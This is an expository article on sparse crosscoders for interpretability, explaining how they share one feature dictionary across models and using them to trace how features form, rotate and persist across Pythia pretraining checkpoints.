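# Crosscoders across training checkpoints and across model families

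## How a crosscoder gives several networks one set of features

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internal activity of several neural networks as they process the same text. It describes that activity with one numbered list of features, so that entry 500 stands for the same thing in every network, such as text in French or a request that the model is about to refuse. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. At first, researchers mostly used it to compare a language model before and after the extra training that turns it into a chat assistant. But the method can also follow one model through its training, or compare models that different companies built to different designs. In these cases, researchers want to know whether separate networks, or one network at different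 times, arrive at the same features.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds an update to a running total called the residual stream. The activation at a given layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus the updates from every layer up to that point.

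Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. An activation of 1,000 numbers can hold at most 1,000 directions that are all at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active on any one token, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference. With features stored this way, each one spreads over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features.

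Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when the features do not outnumber the neurons. They add that the dictionary methods described next can find readable features where there is no superposition, so their success does not settle whether the hypothesis is true.

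### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo the mixing in one model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $a$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one vector $d_i$ for each feature and adds up the active ones:

$$\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

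Here $b$ is a constant offset and $\hat a$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following loss small:

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, with weight $\lambda$. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active features, but that count changes only in jumps and is flat everywhere else, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the feature strengths instead. However, training could lower this sum without reducing the number of active features. Halving every $f_i$ and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. SAEs usually prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one.

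The fraction of variance explained measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. It is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared distance of the activations from their mean, so 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Dead features are dictionary entries that never, or almost never, become active. According to Barez and colleagues, they can make up 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, to see what behaviour changes. It matters because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with features that have little to do with how the model produces its output.

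### Why two separate dictionaries do not line up

Suppose someone trains one SAE on model A and another on model B, and wants to know whether B has A's feature 500. Nothing in the training matches the features of one SAE to those of the other. An SAE's loss doesn't depend on the order of its features, so their numbering is set arbitrarily by the random starting weights.

Reordering the lists would not be enough either. Barez and colleagues report that when two SAEs are trained on the same model and data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. So if a feature of A has no partner in B's dictionary, the models may differ, or the mismatch may come only from separate SAE training runs. And if A's activations have 4,096 numbers and B's have 2,048, nobody can compare the two decoder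 vectors directly, because they are in different spaces.

Lindsey and colleagues match features during training. They accept that, for dictionaries trained on separate layers, it might work in principle to match features afterwards by checking which ones become active on the same text, but they expect the randomness of SAE training to make this hard in practice.

### The crosscoder, step by step

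Call each thing that goes into a crosscoder a source: a model, a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training), or a layer. Write $a^s(x)$ for the activation of source $s$ on input $x$. Every source has its own encoder matrix $W^s_{enc}$, and the crosscoder sums their outputs:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_s W^s_{enc}\,a^s(x)+b_{enc}\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is one list of feature strengths for all the sources together. Every source also has its own decoder, which must rebuild that source's activation from the common list:

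$$\hat a^s(x)=b^s_{dec}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d^s_i$$

The vector $d^s_i$ is what feature $i$ adds to source $s$ per unit of strength. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the sources and a penalty:

$$L=\sum_s\|a^s-\hat a^s\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_s\|d^s_i\|$$

The double bars around $d^s_i$ denote its ordinary length, called the decoder norm. Because the penalty multiplies each strength by the decoder norms, halving $f_i$ and doubling the decoder vectors leaves the penalty unchanged. This closes the SAE's loophole in a different way and lets the decoder vectors have any length, which the method needs because researchers later examine those lengths.

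Under this definition, two features are the same if they become active on the same inputs, even if they point in different directions. Earlier work that Lindsey and colleagues discuss fitted a single dictionary to all layers of a model, and so counted a feature as the same only where its direction stayed the same. Dropping that condition allows sources of different widths. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), for instance, defines the crosscoder for two activation spaces whose dimensions may differ.

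The models share one strength for each feature, so if feature 500 becomes active because of something in model A alone, the decoder for model B still multiplies $d^B_{500}$ by that strength and adds the result to B's reconstruction. Unless other features cancel this contribution, the crosscoder can keep it from spoiling the reconstruction only by making $d^B_{500}$ very short. To tell whether a feature is present in B, one therefore has to look at the norm of its decoder vector for B, since the feature may be active only because of another model. *SharedSAE* (2026) loosens this arrangement by using the same set of active features for all the models but giving each model its own strengths for them.

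### A worked example

In a crosscoder for two models, A's activations might have three numbers and B's two. On some token, A's encoder contributes 1.6 to a feature, B's contributes 0.6, and the offset is −0.2. The sum is 2, and ReLU does not change positive numbers, so the feature has strength 2 for both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder vector | (3, 4, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
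| Contribution at strength 2 | (6, 8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Decoder norm | √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| Relative decoder norm | 5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.91 | 0.5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.09 |

A feature's relative decoder norm is its decoder norm in one model divided by the sum of its decoder norms in both. At 0.5 the feature is equally strong in the two models, and near 1 or 0 it belongs to one of them. For example, a feature with a decoder norm of 5 in model A and 0.5 in model B has a relative decoder norm of about 0.91, so it belongs mostly to model A. If its activation is 2, it adds 2 × (5 + 0.5) = 11 to the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$.

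These numbers are meaningful only if the two models' activations are on a comparable scale. If A's activations were ten times as long as B's, a feature equally important in both models would have a decoder vector ten times as long in A. In their experiment across layers, Lindsey and colleagues address this by normalising each layer's activations separately before training.

Researchers have not agreed on when a feature counts as exclusive to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) stresses that the standard method does not enforce exclusivity during training; researchers judge it afterwards, using a cut-off they choose. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, call a feature exclusive if its relative decoder norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*,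 divide the difference between the two norms by the larger norm, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and set the cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.1. The example feature scores 0.95 on this second measure and counts as exclusive to A, but it does not meet the first paper's cut-off. The second paper's rule allows the shorter decoder vector to be up to a fifth as long as the longer one, while the first paper's allows only about a nineteenth, so counts of exclusive features from different papers are not directly comparable.

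### Why an unneeded decoder vector shrinks

If model B doesn't use a feature, any nonzero decoder vector for it in B adds noise to B's reconstruction and increases the penalty. Both terms of the loss therefore push the vector's length towards zero.

The more delicate case is a feature that B does use, but weakly. Suppose that the right contribution in B is $c$ per unit of strength, that nothing else in the dictionary covers it, and that the crosscoder's decoder vector points the right way with length $r$. With the feature's strength held at $f$, the part of the loss that depends on $r$ is

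$$f^2(c-r)^2+\lambda f r$$

and it is smallest at $r=c-\lambda/(2f)$, or at zero if that expression is negative. With $f=2$ and $\lambda=1$, the penalty takes 0.25 off every decoder norm. A true length of 0.75 comes out as 0.5, and a true length of 0.2 comes out as exactly zero, although the feature is there. In the worked example, decoder norms of 5 and 0.5 would go with true lengths of 5.25 and 0.75, and an honest relative norm of about 0.88 instead of 0.91. So the penalty exaggerates imbalances, and at the extreme it makes a weak shared feature look exclusive. Minder and colleagues call that extreme case complete shrinkage and found it in practice.

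An alternative to penalising the sum of the norms is to treat the decoder vectors of A and B as one long vector and penalise its length. In the example, that length is √(25 + 0.25), or about 5.02. Model B's part then adds only 0.02 to the penalty per unit of strength, against 0.5 under the sum, so the penalty does little to remove it during training. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that the sum leads to exclusive features and the joint length does not. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, but they concede that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction and overall sparsity for anyone not interested in exclusive features.

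Even with the summed penalty, a crosscoder with a dictionary of limited size tends to favour shared features over exclusive ones. A shared feature is penalised twice, but it also reduces error in both models.

Many later crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that fixes the average number of active features per input at $k$. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the version that Minder and colleagues use scores each feature on each input by multiplying its strength by the sum of its decoder norms. It keeps the $n \cdot k$ highest scoring activations in the batch and sets the rest to zero. The example feature's score is 11, the same number as before, but it now only determines whether the feature is kept. Difficult inputs can use more than $k$ features, and easy ones fewer. After training, a learned threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one input does not depend on the other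 inputs in the batch. Because decoder length is no longer penalized, a decoder vector that slightly improves B's reconstruction can stay at its proper length, while one that does not help still shrinks because of the error it causes.

In either version, a crosscoder can reconstruct one source well and another badly, and a single figure for variance explained may hide that. Clive-Griffin, who replicated a crosscoder experiment, describes computing the unexplained variance for each model and averaging the results, and considers joining the activations into one vector instead. Reporting the separate figures would be more informative than either method. The common numbering of features also holds only within one crosscoder. Training it again from a different seed produces a second list of features that has to be matched to the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes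 checking for this by training each crosscoder with three seeds and counting two features as a match if the cosine between their decoder vectors is above 0.7.

### What the 2024 note tested

Lindsey and colleagues presented their work as a preliminary note, comparable to results at a lab meeting. In their first experiment, they trained one crosscoder on all the layers of a single 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one for each layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss because it did not store the same feature again for every layer. However, when trained with large amounts of compute, it needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after. Their directions changed from layer to layer even where the features stayed strong.

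The second experiment compared Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, with its base model. The crosscoder had a million features and used activations from the middle layer of each model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, with a large group of shared features in the middle and between four and five thousand features exclusive to one model on either side. Almost all shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that the finetuned model uses those concepts in a new way, but did not investigate. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features, which is a weakness in a method meant mainly to find differences between models.

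The third experiment compared three models of increasing size, rather than a base model and its chat version. It used ten evenly spaced layers from each model, so every feature had 30 decoder norms. The researchers then looked for groups of layers that tend to share features. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the later layers another, but the middle layers of the smallest model and those of the two larger models fell into different groups. The researchers took this as a hint that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. The evidence is limited because it comes from one analysis with four groups, and they did not inspect the features behind those groups.

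### Versions, families and checkpoints

The note claims that a crosscoder can in principle be applied to any models, and to as many as the available computing power allows, though it did not test the method that broadly. Three uses beyond the base-and-chat pair have grown out of that claim, and they differ in how much the models have in common.

One use of a crosscoder is to compare successive versions of a product. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of model diffing to a team at OpenAI in 2018, and compare it to software review, where a reviewer reads what has changed since the last release instead of the whole program. For a model, the reviewer wants a list of the features exclusive to the new version. If the new version is a finetuned copy of the old one, there are alternatives to a joint dictionary. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start from an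 SAE trained on the model before finetuning and then finetune the dictionary as well, which keeps a link between old and new entries. If the developer has trained the new version from scratch, there may be no common starting point, and the comparison becomes as hard as the next one in this section.

Anthropic likens comparing models from unrelated families to checking an encyclopedia against a new edition in another language, and the standard crosscoder to a basic bilingual dictionary. Such models can differ in width, number of layers and training data, and they often split text into tokens differently, so it is not obvious which activations correspond. It is also unclear which layers correspond. The 2024 note suggests including several layers of each model in that case, but it contains no experiment on models from different families.

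Checkpoints of a single training run are the easiest models to combine in a crosscoder because they share an architecture and a tokenizer, and each developed from the one before. Each feature has a decoder norm for every checkpoint, rather than a single ratio between two models, and this series can show roughly when the feature appeared and whether it lasted. The 2024 note suggests that crosscoders might help answer when features form during training, but again does not test this. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) both took up the question.

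## How features appear, turn and persist during pretraining

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Xuyang Ge and colleagues at Fudan University and two research institutes in Shanghai use a single crosscoder to follow features from a model's random starting weights to its finished state. As far as they know, nobody had trained crosscoders on the checkpoints of a pretraining run before. They posted a first version in September 2025, and the 2026 version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, adds tests on other models, random seeds and datasets.

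Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders for two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models were Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B (the names give the number of parameters), and the activations came mostly from a middle layer. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each training run: one before training, one at every power of two up to step 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Ge and colleagues used 32 of these, taking all 20 from before step 10,000 to see early changes in as much detail as possible, and 12 from the remaining 93% of the run. Each crosscoder processed 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a large text collection.

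The biggest dictionary for the small model had 98,304 features, or 128 for each of the 768 numbers in an activation. Every feature needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every checkpoint, so this crosscoder has about 4.8 billion weights, roughly thirty times as many as the small model has. The number of weights grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which is why Ge and colleagues did not use all 154. Their dictionary for the large model had 32,768 features, or only eight for each number in an activation.

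Sharing one dictionary among 32 checkpoints worsens reconstruction only slightly. Ge and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint. These SAEs explained about as much of the variance as the crosscoder, with about as many active features, although each had only one checkpoint to fit.

### Reading a feature's history from its decoder norms

Training the crosscoder shrinks a feature's decoder vector for any checkpoint where the feature is not needed. Ge and colleagues therefore plot each feature's decoder norm across the 32 checkpoints, and read a rising norm as the feature forming and a falling norm as the feature fading.

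They also change the rule for when a feature is active. The encoder still computes one strength $z_i(x)$ for feature $i$ from all 32 checkpoints together. But the feature counts as active at checkpoint $\theta$ only if its contribution there is large enough:

$$f_i^\theta(x)=\begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{if } z_i(x)\,\|d_i^\theta\|>t_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_i^\theta$ is the feature's decoder vector for that checkpoint, and $t_i$ is a threshold that the crosscoder learns for each feature. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, use the same rule and explain that if the threshold applied to the shared strength alone, a feature would be active on a given input at every checkpoint or at none. As a side effect, a feature's decoder norm stays slightly above zero even at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so counting the checkpoints where a feature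 exists requires a cut-off.

To check whether the decoder norm measures a feature's presence, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers based on one direction in the activations. For each feature and checkpoint, a probe used only that checkpoint's activations to predict whether the feature was active. If the norm is a good measure, probes should make larger errors where the norm is small, and they did. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 over the features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

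This is good evidence, because the probe uses one checkpoint while the crosscoder's encoder uses all of them. But the test used the smallest dictionary, with 6,144 features, whereas most of the findings come from the one with 98,304. The spread also means the norm tracks some features much less closely than the average. And a feature that is absent before step 1,000 and present afterwards would produce a strong correlation even if the norm were a poor measure of its strength at later checkpoints.

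The height of a feature's curve is less informative than its shape. As He and colleagues point out, the reconstructions, the threshold rule and the sparsity penalty do not fix the balance between a feature's decoder norms and its activation strengths, so a norm of 0.6 in one feature and 0.3 in another does not show that the first is twice as strong. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem in their plots by scaling each curve to a peak of 1.

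### Features from the start and features from step 1,000

Ge and colleagues plot 50 randomly chosen features for each model, and most of them follow one of two courses. Initialization features, as they call them, already have a substantial decoder norm at step 0. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline slowly. Emergent features have norms close to zero until about step 1,000, when the norms start to grow. They reach their peaks at different points after that, some gradually and others abruptly.

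A network with random weights can have features because it gives each token its own random vector. A feature that stands for one particular token therefore has a direction in the activations before training. The other results fit this explanation. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, where features for single tokens are common, most features exist from the start. When Ge and colleagues looked through the features of a GPT-2 model, they again found that the initialization features carried information about individual tokens, while the more complex patterns were among the emergent features.

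The two courses were nearly the same in two more copies of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, in a crosscoder trained on educational web pages, and in one trained on 16 checkpoints instead of 32. In each case, emergent features rose from about step 1,000. They also appeared from about step 1,000 in Stanford University's GPT-2 model, but there the norms of the initialization features peaked later in training instead of at the start. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the vectors that GPT-2 adds to mark each token's position. At the start of training, these vectors are larger than the token vectors. The crosscoder scales every checkpoint's activations to the same average length, so the token features get a smaller share. A feature's norm can therefore rise because something else in the activation shrinks.

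The timing of the transition is only approximate, because Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. A feature that began to form at step 600 would first show up at step 1,000. The reruns with new seeds also keep Pythia's architecture and training recipe, so they cannot separate the effects of the data from those of the recipe. Ge and colleagues looked at two other families of open models, BLOOM and OLMo, but found that neither had checkpoints early enough to show the transition.

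### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues compare each emergent feature's decoder vectors at different checkpoints and find that the directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly at right angles. After that the vectors turn slowly, and at the end of training they still clearly resemble their directions just after step 1,000.

In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so vectors at nearly right angles are about as similar as unrelated ones. Ge and colleagues describe this as a drastic shift in direction. A simpler reading is that the early decoder vector may be a small remnant that doesn't represent a feature, since their figures here cover emergent features, which by definition barely exist before step 1,000. In that case, the turn near step 1,000 and the appearance of these features are the same event. This reading doesn't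 apply to the slow rotation afterwards, because by then the vectors are long enough for their direction to be meaningful.

### How long features last

Ge and colleagues measure a feature's persistence by counting the checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. They find that most emergent features exceed this threshold at more than 60% of the checkpoints, and they conclude that language models retain what they learn.

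The count depends heavily on where the checkpoints are. Eleven of the 32 come before step 1,000, in the first 0.7% of training, and only eight cover the last two thirds. The table shows some hypothetical cases.

| Feature present | Checkpoints out of 32 | Share of checkpoints | Share of training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the start to step 512 | 11 | 34% | 0.4% |
| From step 1,000 to step 34,000 | 13 | 41% | 23% |
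| From step 47,000 to the end | 8 | 25% | 67% |
| From step 1,000 to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |

A feature that appears at step 1,000 and never fades spans 66% of the checkpoints, so a typical lifetime above 60% is close to the maximum for such a feature. But a feature that first passes the cut-off at step 3,000 can span at most 19 checkpoints, or 59%, so a feature must pass the cut-off by step 2,000 to exceed 60%. The statistic therefore mostly shows that many features form early and then stay. A feature that forms at step 47,000 would count as short-lived even if it lasted for two thirds of the run.

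The cut-off adds another complication because the height of a norm curve is partly arbitrary. Under Ge and colleagues' definition of lifetime, a feature with small decoder vectors and large strengths gets a shorter lifetime than an equivalent feature with large decoder vectors and small strengths. Measuring each norm against the feature's own peak and weighting each checkpoint by the number of steps it represents would give a better estimate.

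### Simple features first

For the 6.9B model, Ge and colleagues wrote rules that identify three well-known kinds of feature by the text on which each feature is most active.

- A previous-token feature depends on which token came just before. Its rule requires the preceding token to be the same in over 80% of cases, while the current token varies.
- An induction feature helps the model continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dalloway" has occurred earlier, the feature becomes active at the next "Mrs" and helps to predict "Dalloway". The rule excludes features that are already active the first time the pair appears.
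- A context-sensitive feature is active on very many tokens within a particular kind of text but is rare elsewhere.

Previous-token features appear first, around steps 1,000 to 5,000. The other two kinds appear later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense for induction. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and earlier research found that heads for induction rely on heads that look up the previous token.

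The evidence that complex features generally come later is weaker. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (a rich theme across diverse contexts), based on the text that activates them most. Features rated more complex tended to reach their peak decoder norm later (r = 0.309, p = 0.002), but complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in peak time. With 100 features, the usual 95% interval for r runs from about 0.12 to 0.48, so the trend is probably real but could be very slight. The correlation is also with the time of the peak, which can come long after a feature first forms.

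### When a feature starts to respond to different text

On a given input, each feature has a single strength shared by all checkpoints, which limits the kinds of change a crosscoder can represent. Ge and colleagues do not examine this limit directly, but some of its consequences follow from their equations.

A crosscoder can represent a feature that widens to cover new words during training, provided that the feature's decoder norm grows at the same time and the new words get lower strengths than the old ones. Suppose a feature is active only on plural nouns for people early in training and on all plural nouns later. By the threshold rule, the feature is active wherever its strength exceeds $t_i/\|d_i^\theta\|$. Let the threshold $t_i$ be 0.6, and let the strength be 1 on "teachers" and 0.4 on "tables". At a checkpoint where the decoder norm is 1, the cut-off is 0.6 and only "teachers" activates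 the feature. At a later checkpoint where the norm is 2, the cut-off is 0.3 and both words activate it. Someone who looks only at the norm curve will see the feature getting stronger and may miss that it now covers more text.

A single dictionary entry cannot represent a feature that stops responding to some words while its norm grows, or one that switches from one set of words to another. In such cases, the crosscoder can learn one entry with a compromise strength, which leaves some reconstruction error, or it can use several entries, one for each period. If it uses several, the norm curves show one feature disappearing and another appearing, even though the model may have changed only gradually.

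Ge and colleagues observed this kind of splitting in their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, where three features are active on long passages with repeated text, but each exists only during its own stretch of training. They searched dictionaries of different sizes for features with a similar direction and found three in the dictionary with 6,144 features and eight in the one with 98,304. Yet almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had just one of them active. The number of births and deaths therefore depends partly on dictionary size. Ge and colleagues consider such splitting rare and found it mainly among features that are active very often. They suggest that the features refine what they respond to as training goes on.

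The three split features contribute to induction, so the example affects how to interpret the order in which features appear. If similar splitting happened in the 6.9B model, some of the induction features that appear as late as step 100,000 might be successors to earlier ones, and the steps at which they appear would not show when the model first learned to continue repeated text. The larger model's dictionary is small relative to its activations, which should reduce the problem, but even the smallest dictionary for Pythia-160M had three versions of the feature.

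A shared list of features is also harder to maintain when the checkpoints differ a lot. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, crosscoders trained on two or three checkpoints had more dead features when the checkpoints were further apart in training. Putting the crosscoders' reconstructions into the model raised its prediction loss by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were further apart, compared with mostly less than 0.2 when they were closer.

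### Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint

The alternative is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and match their features afterwards. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trains an SAE of 32,768 features on each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10 to step 988,240. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) instead starts each SAE from the weights of the previous one, so features tend to keep the same index across checkpoints.

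The most direct comparison with the crosscoder results comes from Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained independent SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, in four layers of each model. They ran 20,000 tokens through the models and paired features from neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on those tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature as surviving if a chain of these pairs led from step 1,000 to the end of training.

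On this measure, most features do not last. Stecher and colleagues sorted the features at step 1,000 by how broadly they were active. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter survived, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. These results look very different from those of a crosscoder in which most features last nearly as long as they could.

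Part of the gap probably comes from the SAEs. A chain from step 1,000 to the end has five links. If every link holds equally often, a survival rate of 0.6% corresponds to a match rate of about 36% per link, and a survival rate of 43% corresponds to about 84%. But two SAEs trained on the same model often share fewer than half of their features, so a match rate of 36% for narrow features might occur even if the model did not change between checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also trained their SAEs for only 4,000 steps with batches of 64, which may make them less stable. Ge and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 390,000 steps. Stecher and colleagues ran controls with different starting weights and with longer training, but a convincing estimate of turnover would compare the match rate between checkpoints with the match rate between two SAEs trained on a single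 checkpoint.

The crosscoder, by contrast, understates turnover. For a given text, it assigns each feature one activation strength shared by all the checkpoints. This favours features that respond to the same text throughout, which partly explains the long lifetimes. The true turnover probably lies between the two results.

The two methods seem to disagree in the opposite way about broadly active features. These features survive best in the SAE study, while Ge and colleagues find that frequently active features are the most likely to split. Both can be true if what these features respond to changes slowly. Matching at a correlation of 0.5 can still pair features that change a good deal from one checkpoint to the next, whereas a large crosscoder works better with a separate entry for each version.

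The methods agree on other points. Stecher and colleagues identify about 50 especially persistent features in each model, and roughly a third of these are weakly active at step 0. The rate at which new features appear drops about fortyfold over the first 1,000 steps. The researchers also have separate evidence that features rotate. By step 1,000 the persistent features are active on much the same text as in the finished model, but their decoder vectors are nearly unrelated to the final ones. To test whether this matters, they put the step-1,000 decoder vectors into the final model's dictionary. In Pythia-160M this raised the prediction loss by 0.96 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), slightly more than the 0.90 nats from deleting the features, so the early directions were useless to the finished network.

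That result is hard to reconcile with Ge and colleagues' finding that the directions just after step 1,000 clearly resemble the final ones. The SAE study has no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so the directions may settle soon after step 1,000, after the SAE study's early checkpoint but before the one Ge and colleagues used.

### From features to task performance

None of this shows that the model uses the features, so Ge and colleagues estimate how much each one contributes to three simple tasks in Pythia-160M, with 1,000 examples per task. The first is subject-verb agreement, where the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The teachers near the desk". The second is induction, tested on repeated sequences of random tokens. The third is indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink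 to" with "Mary".

For agreement and indirect objects, each example $x$ has a corrupted counterpart $\tilde x$, for instance with a singular noun in place of the plural. The metric $m$ is the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the right and the wrong answer. The attribution of feature $i$ at checkpoint $\theta$ is then

$$\mathrm{attr}_i^\theta=\big[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

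The bracket is the change in the feature's strength between the two inputs. The derivative measures how a small increase in that strength affects the metric. If the strength is 2 on the original input and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the derivative is 0.4, the feature's estimated contribution to the difference in the metric is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The derivative depends on the checkpoint's decoder vector and on the layers above it, so a feature can have a different attribution at every checkpoint even though its strength is the same across checkpoints.

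This linear estimate can be wrong because networks are nonlinear. If the metric has already levelled off, the derivative at the original input may be close to zero even if the feature contributed most to the metric. Ge and colleagues therefore average the derivative over ten points between the corrupted feature strengths and the original ones. For induction, which has no natural corrupted version, they measure the log probability of the correct token and start from a strength of zero.

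In the agreement task where a phrase separates subject and verb, the top features form a plausible mechanism. Two respond to plural nouns, one of them specifically to plural subjects. Another marks compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk", and two more detect where such a phrase ends. The plural features appear before the phrase features. Three of the phrase features are each the largest contributor at different points in training, which suggests that the model replaces parts of its mechanism while performing the same task.

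The researchers then tested the estimates by ablation, removing features and measuring the effect. They ranked the features by average attribution over all the checkpoints and removed either the top $k$ or all the others, with $k$ between 1 and 500. They report that tens of features are enough to disrupt or restore performance across checkpoints, and call these features necessary and sufficient.

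Ge and colleagues' own appendix results for indirect objects contradict their claim that the top features are sufficient. Removing those features clearly hurts performance, but keeping only them does not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features distinguishing the two names are only part of what the task needs. The claim therefore holds at most for agreement and induction, in one layer of a small model.

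Ge and colleagues tested random sets of features in only one agreement variant, where the random sets had far less effect than the selected features. This is a weak control, because nearly all of the dictionary's 98,304 features are inactive on any given sentence, so removing a few dozen at random should change very little. A related experiment by He and colleagues uses a stricter control. They choose features on half of the examples, then test them on the other half against random features with similar decoder norms and activity. Ranking features by their average effect over all checkpoints favours those that last, and could miss one that matters a great deal for a short time. The RelIE measure in *Crosscoding Through Time* instead compares a feature's effects between individual checkpoints.

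### A statistical phase and a feature phase

The loss falls fastest in the first thousand steps, before most emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that the model learns simple statistics of the text during this early statistical phase, then reduces the loss further in a feature-learning phase by forming sparse features in superposition. They offer two kinds of evidence.

Ge and colleagues estimated from 10 million tokens how often each token occurs overall and how often it follows any given token. They then measured how far the model's predictions were from each set of frequencies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Both divergences fell quickly to low values early in training. At about the same time, the training loss came close to the lowest value a model could reach using these frequencies alone.

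The second concerns how the features share the available dimensions. For each feature at each checkpoint, Ge and colleagues compute

$$D_i=\frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat d_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the decoder vector scaled to length one. A feature of length one at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. If two such features lie along the same line and overlap with nothing else, each gets 1/2. The total over all features first falls and then rises around the turning point. In Pythia-160M it eventually reaches about 70% of the available dimensions, or some 540 out of 768. Ge and colleagues infer that the initialization features get squeezed together to make room for the emergent ones.

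The first result is good evidence that the model learns frequencies early, but it does not show that the model does so without features. Predicting the next token from the current one alone requires only the current token's identity, which the initialization features already carry. The early phase may therefore consist largely of learning to use those features. The second result depends on the dictionary, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge when they attribute the lower total in the 6.9B model to its smaller number of features.

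Measurements made without a dictionary partly support Ge and colleagues' two-phase account. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured how many directions the activations effectively use in Pythia and OLMo models. They found three phases. The activations first collapse onto a few dominant directions while the learning rate is still rising, then expand into many, and later concentrate again along the main ones. The collapse and expansion resemble the fall and rise in total dimensionality. However, Li and colleagues associate the expansion with growing memorization of n-grams (short sequences of tokens), whereas Ge and colleagues hold that the model learns such statistics before the features form. The two accounts are compatible if the model learns pairs of tokens first and longer sequences later, but then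 statistical learning continues well into the feature phase.

He and colleagues find a transition at nearly the same time in the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their crosscoder takes the weights of this matrix at 32 checkpoints as its input, so it needs no text. In Pythia, the unembedding reorganises most strongly between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. This range includes step 1,000, which suggests that the turning point is not limited to middle layers or to crosscoders trained on activations.

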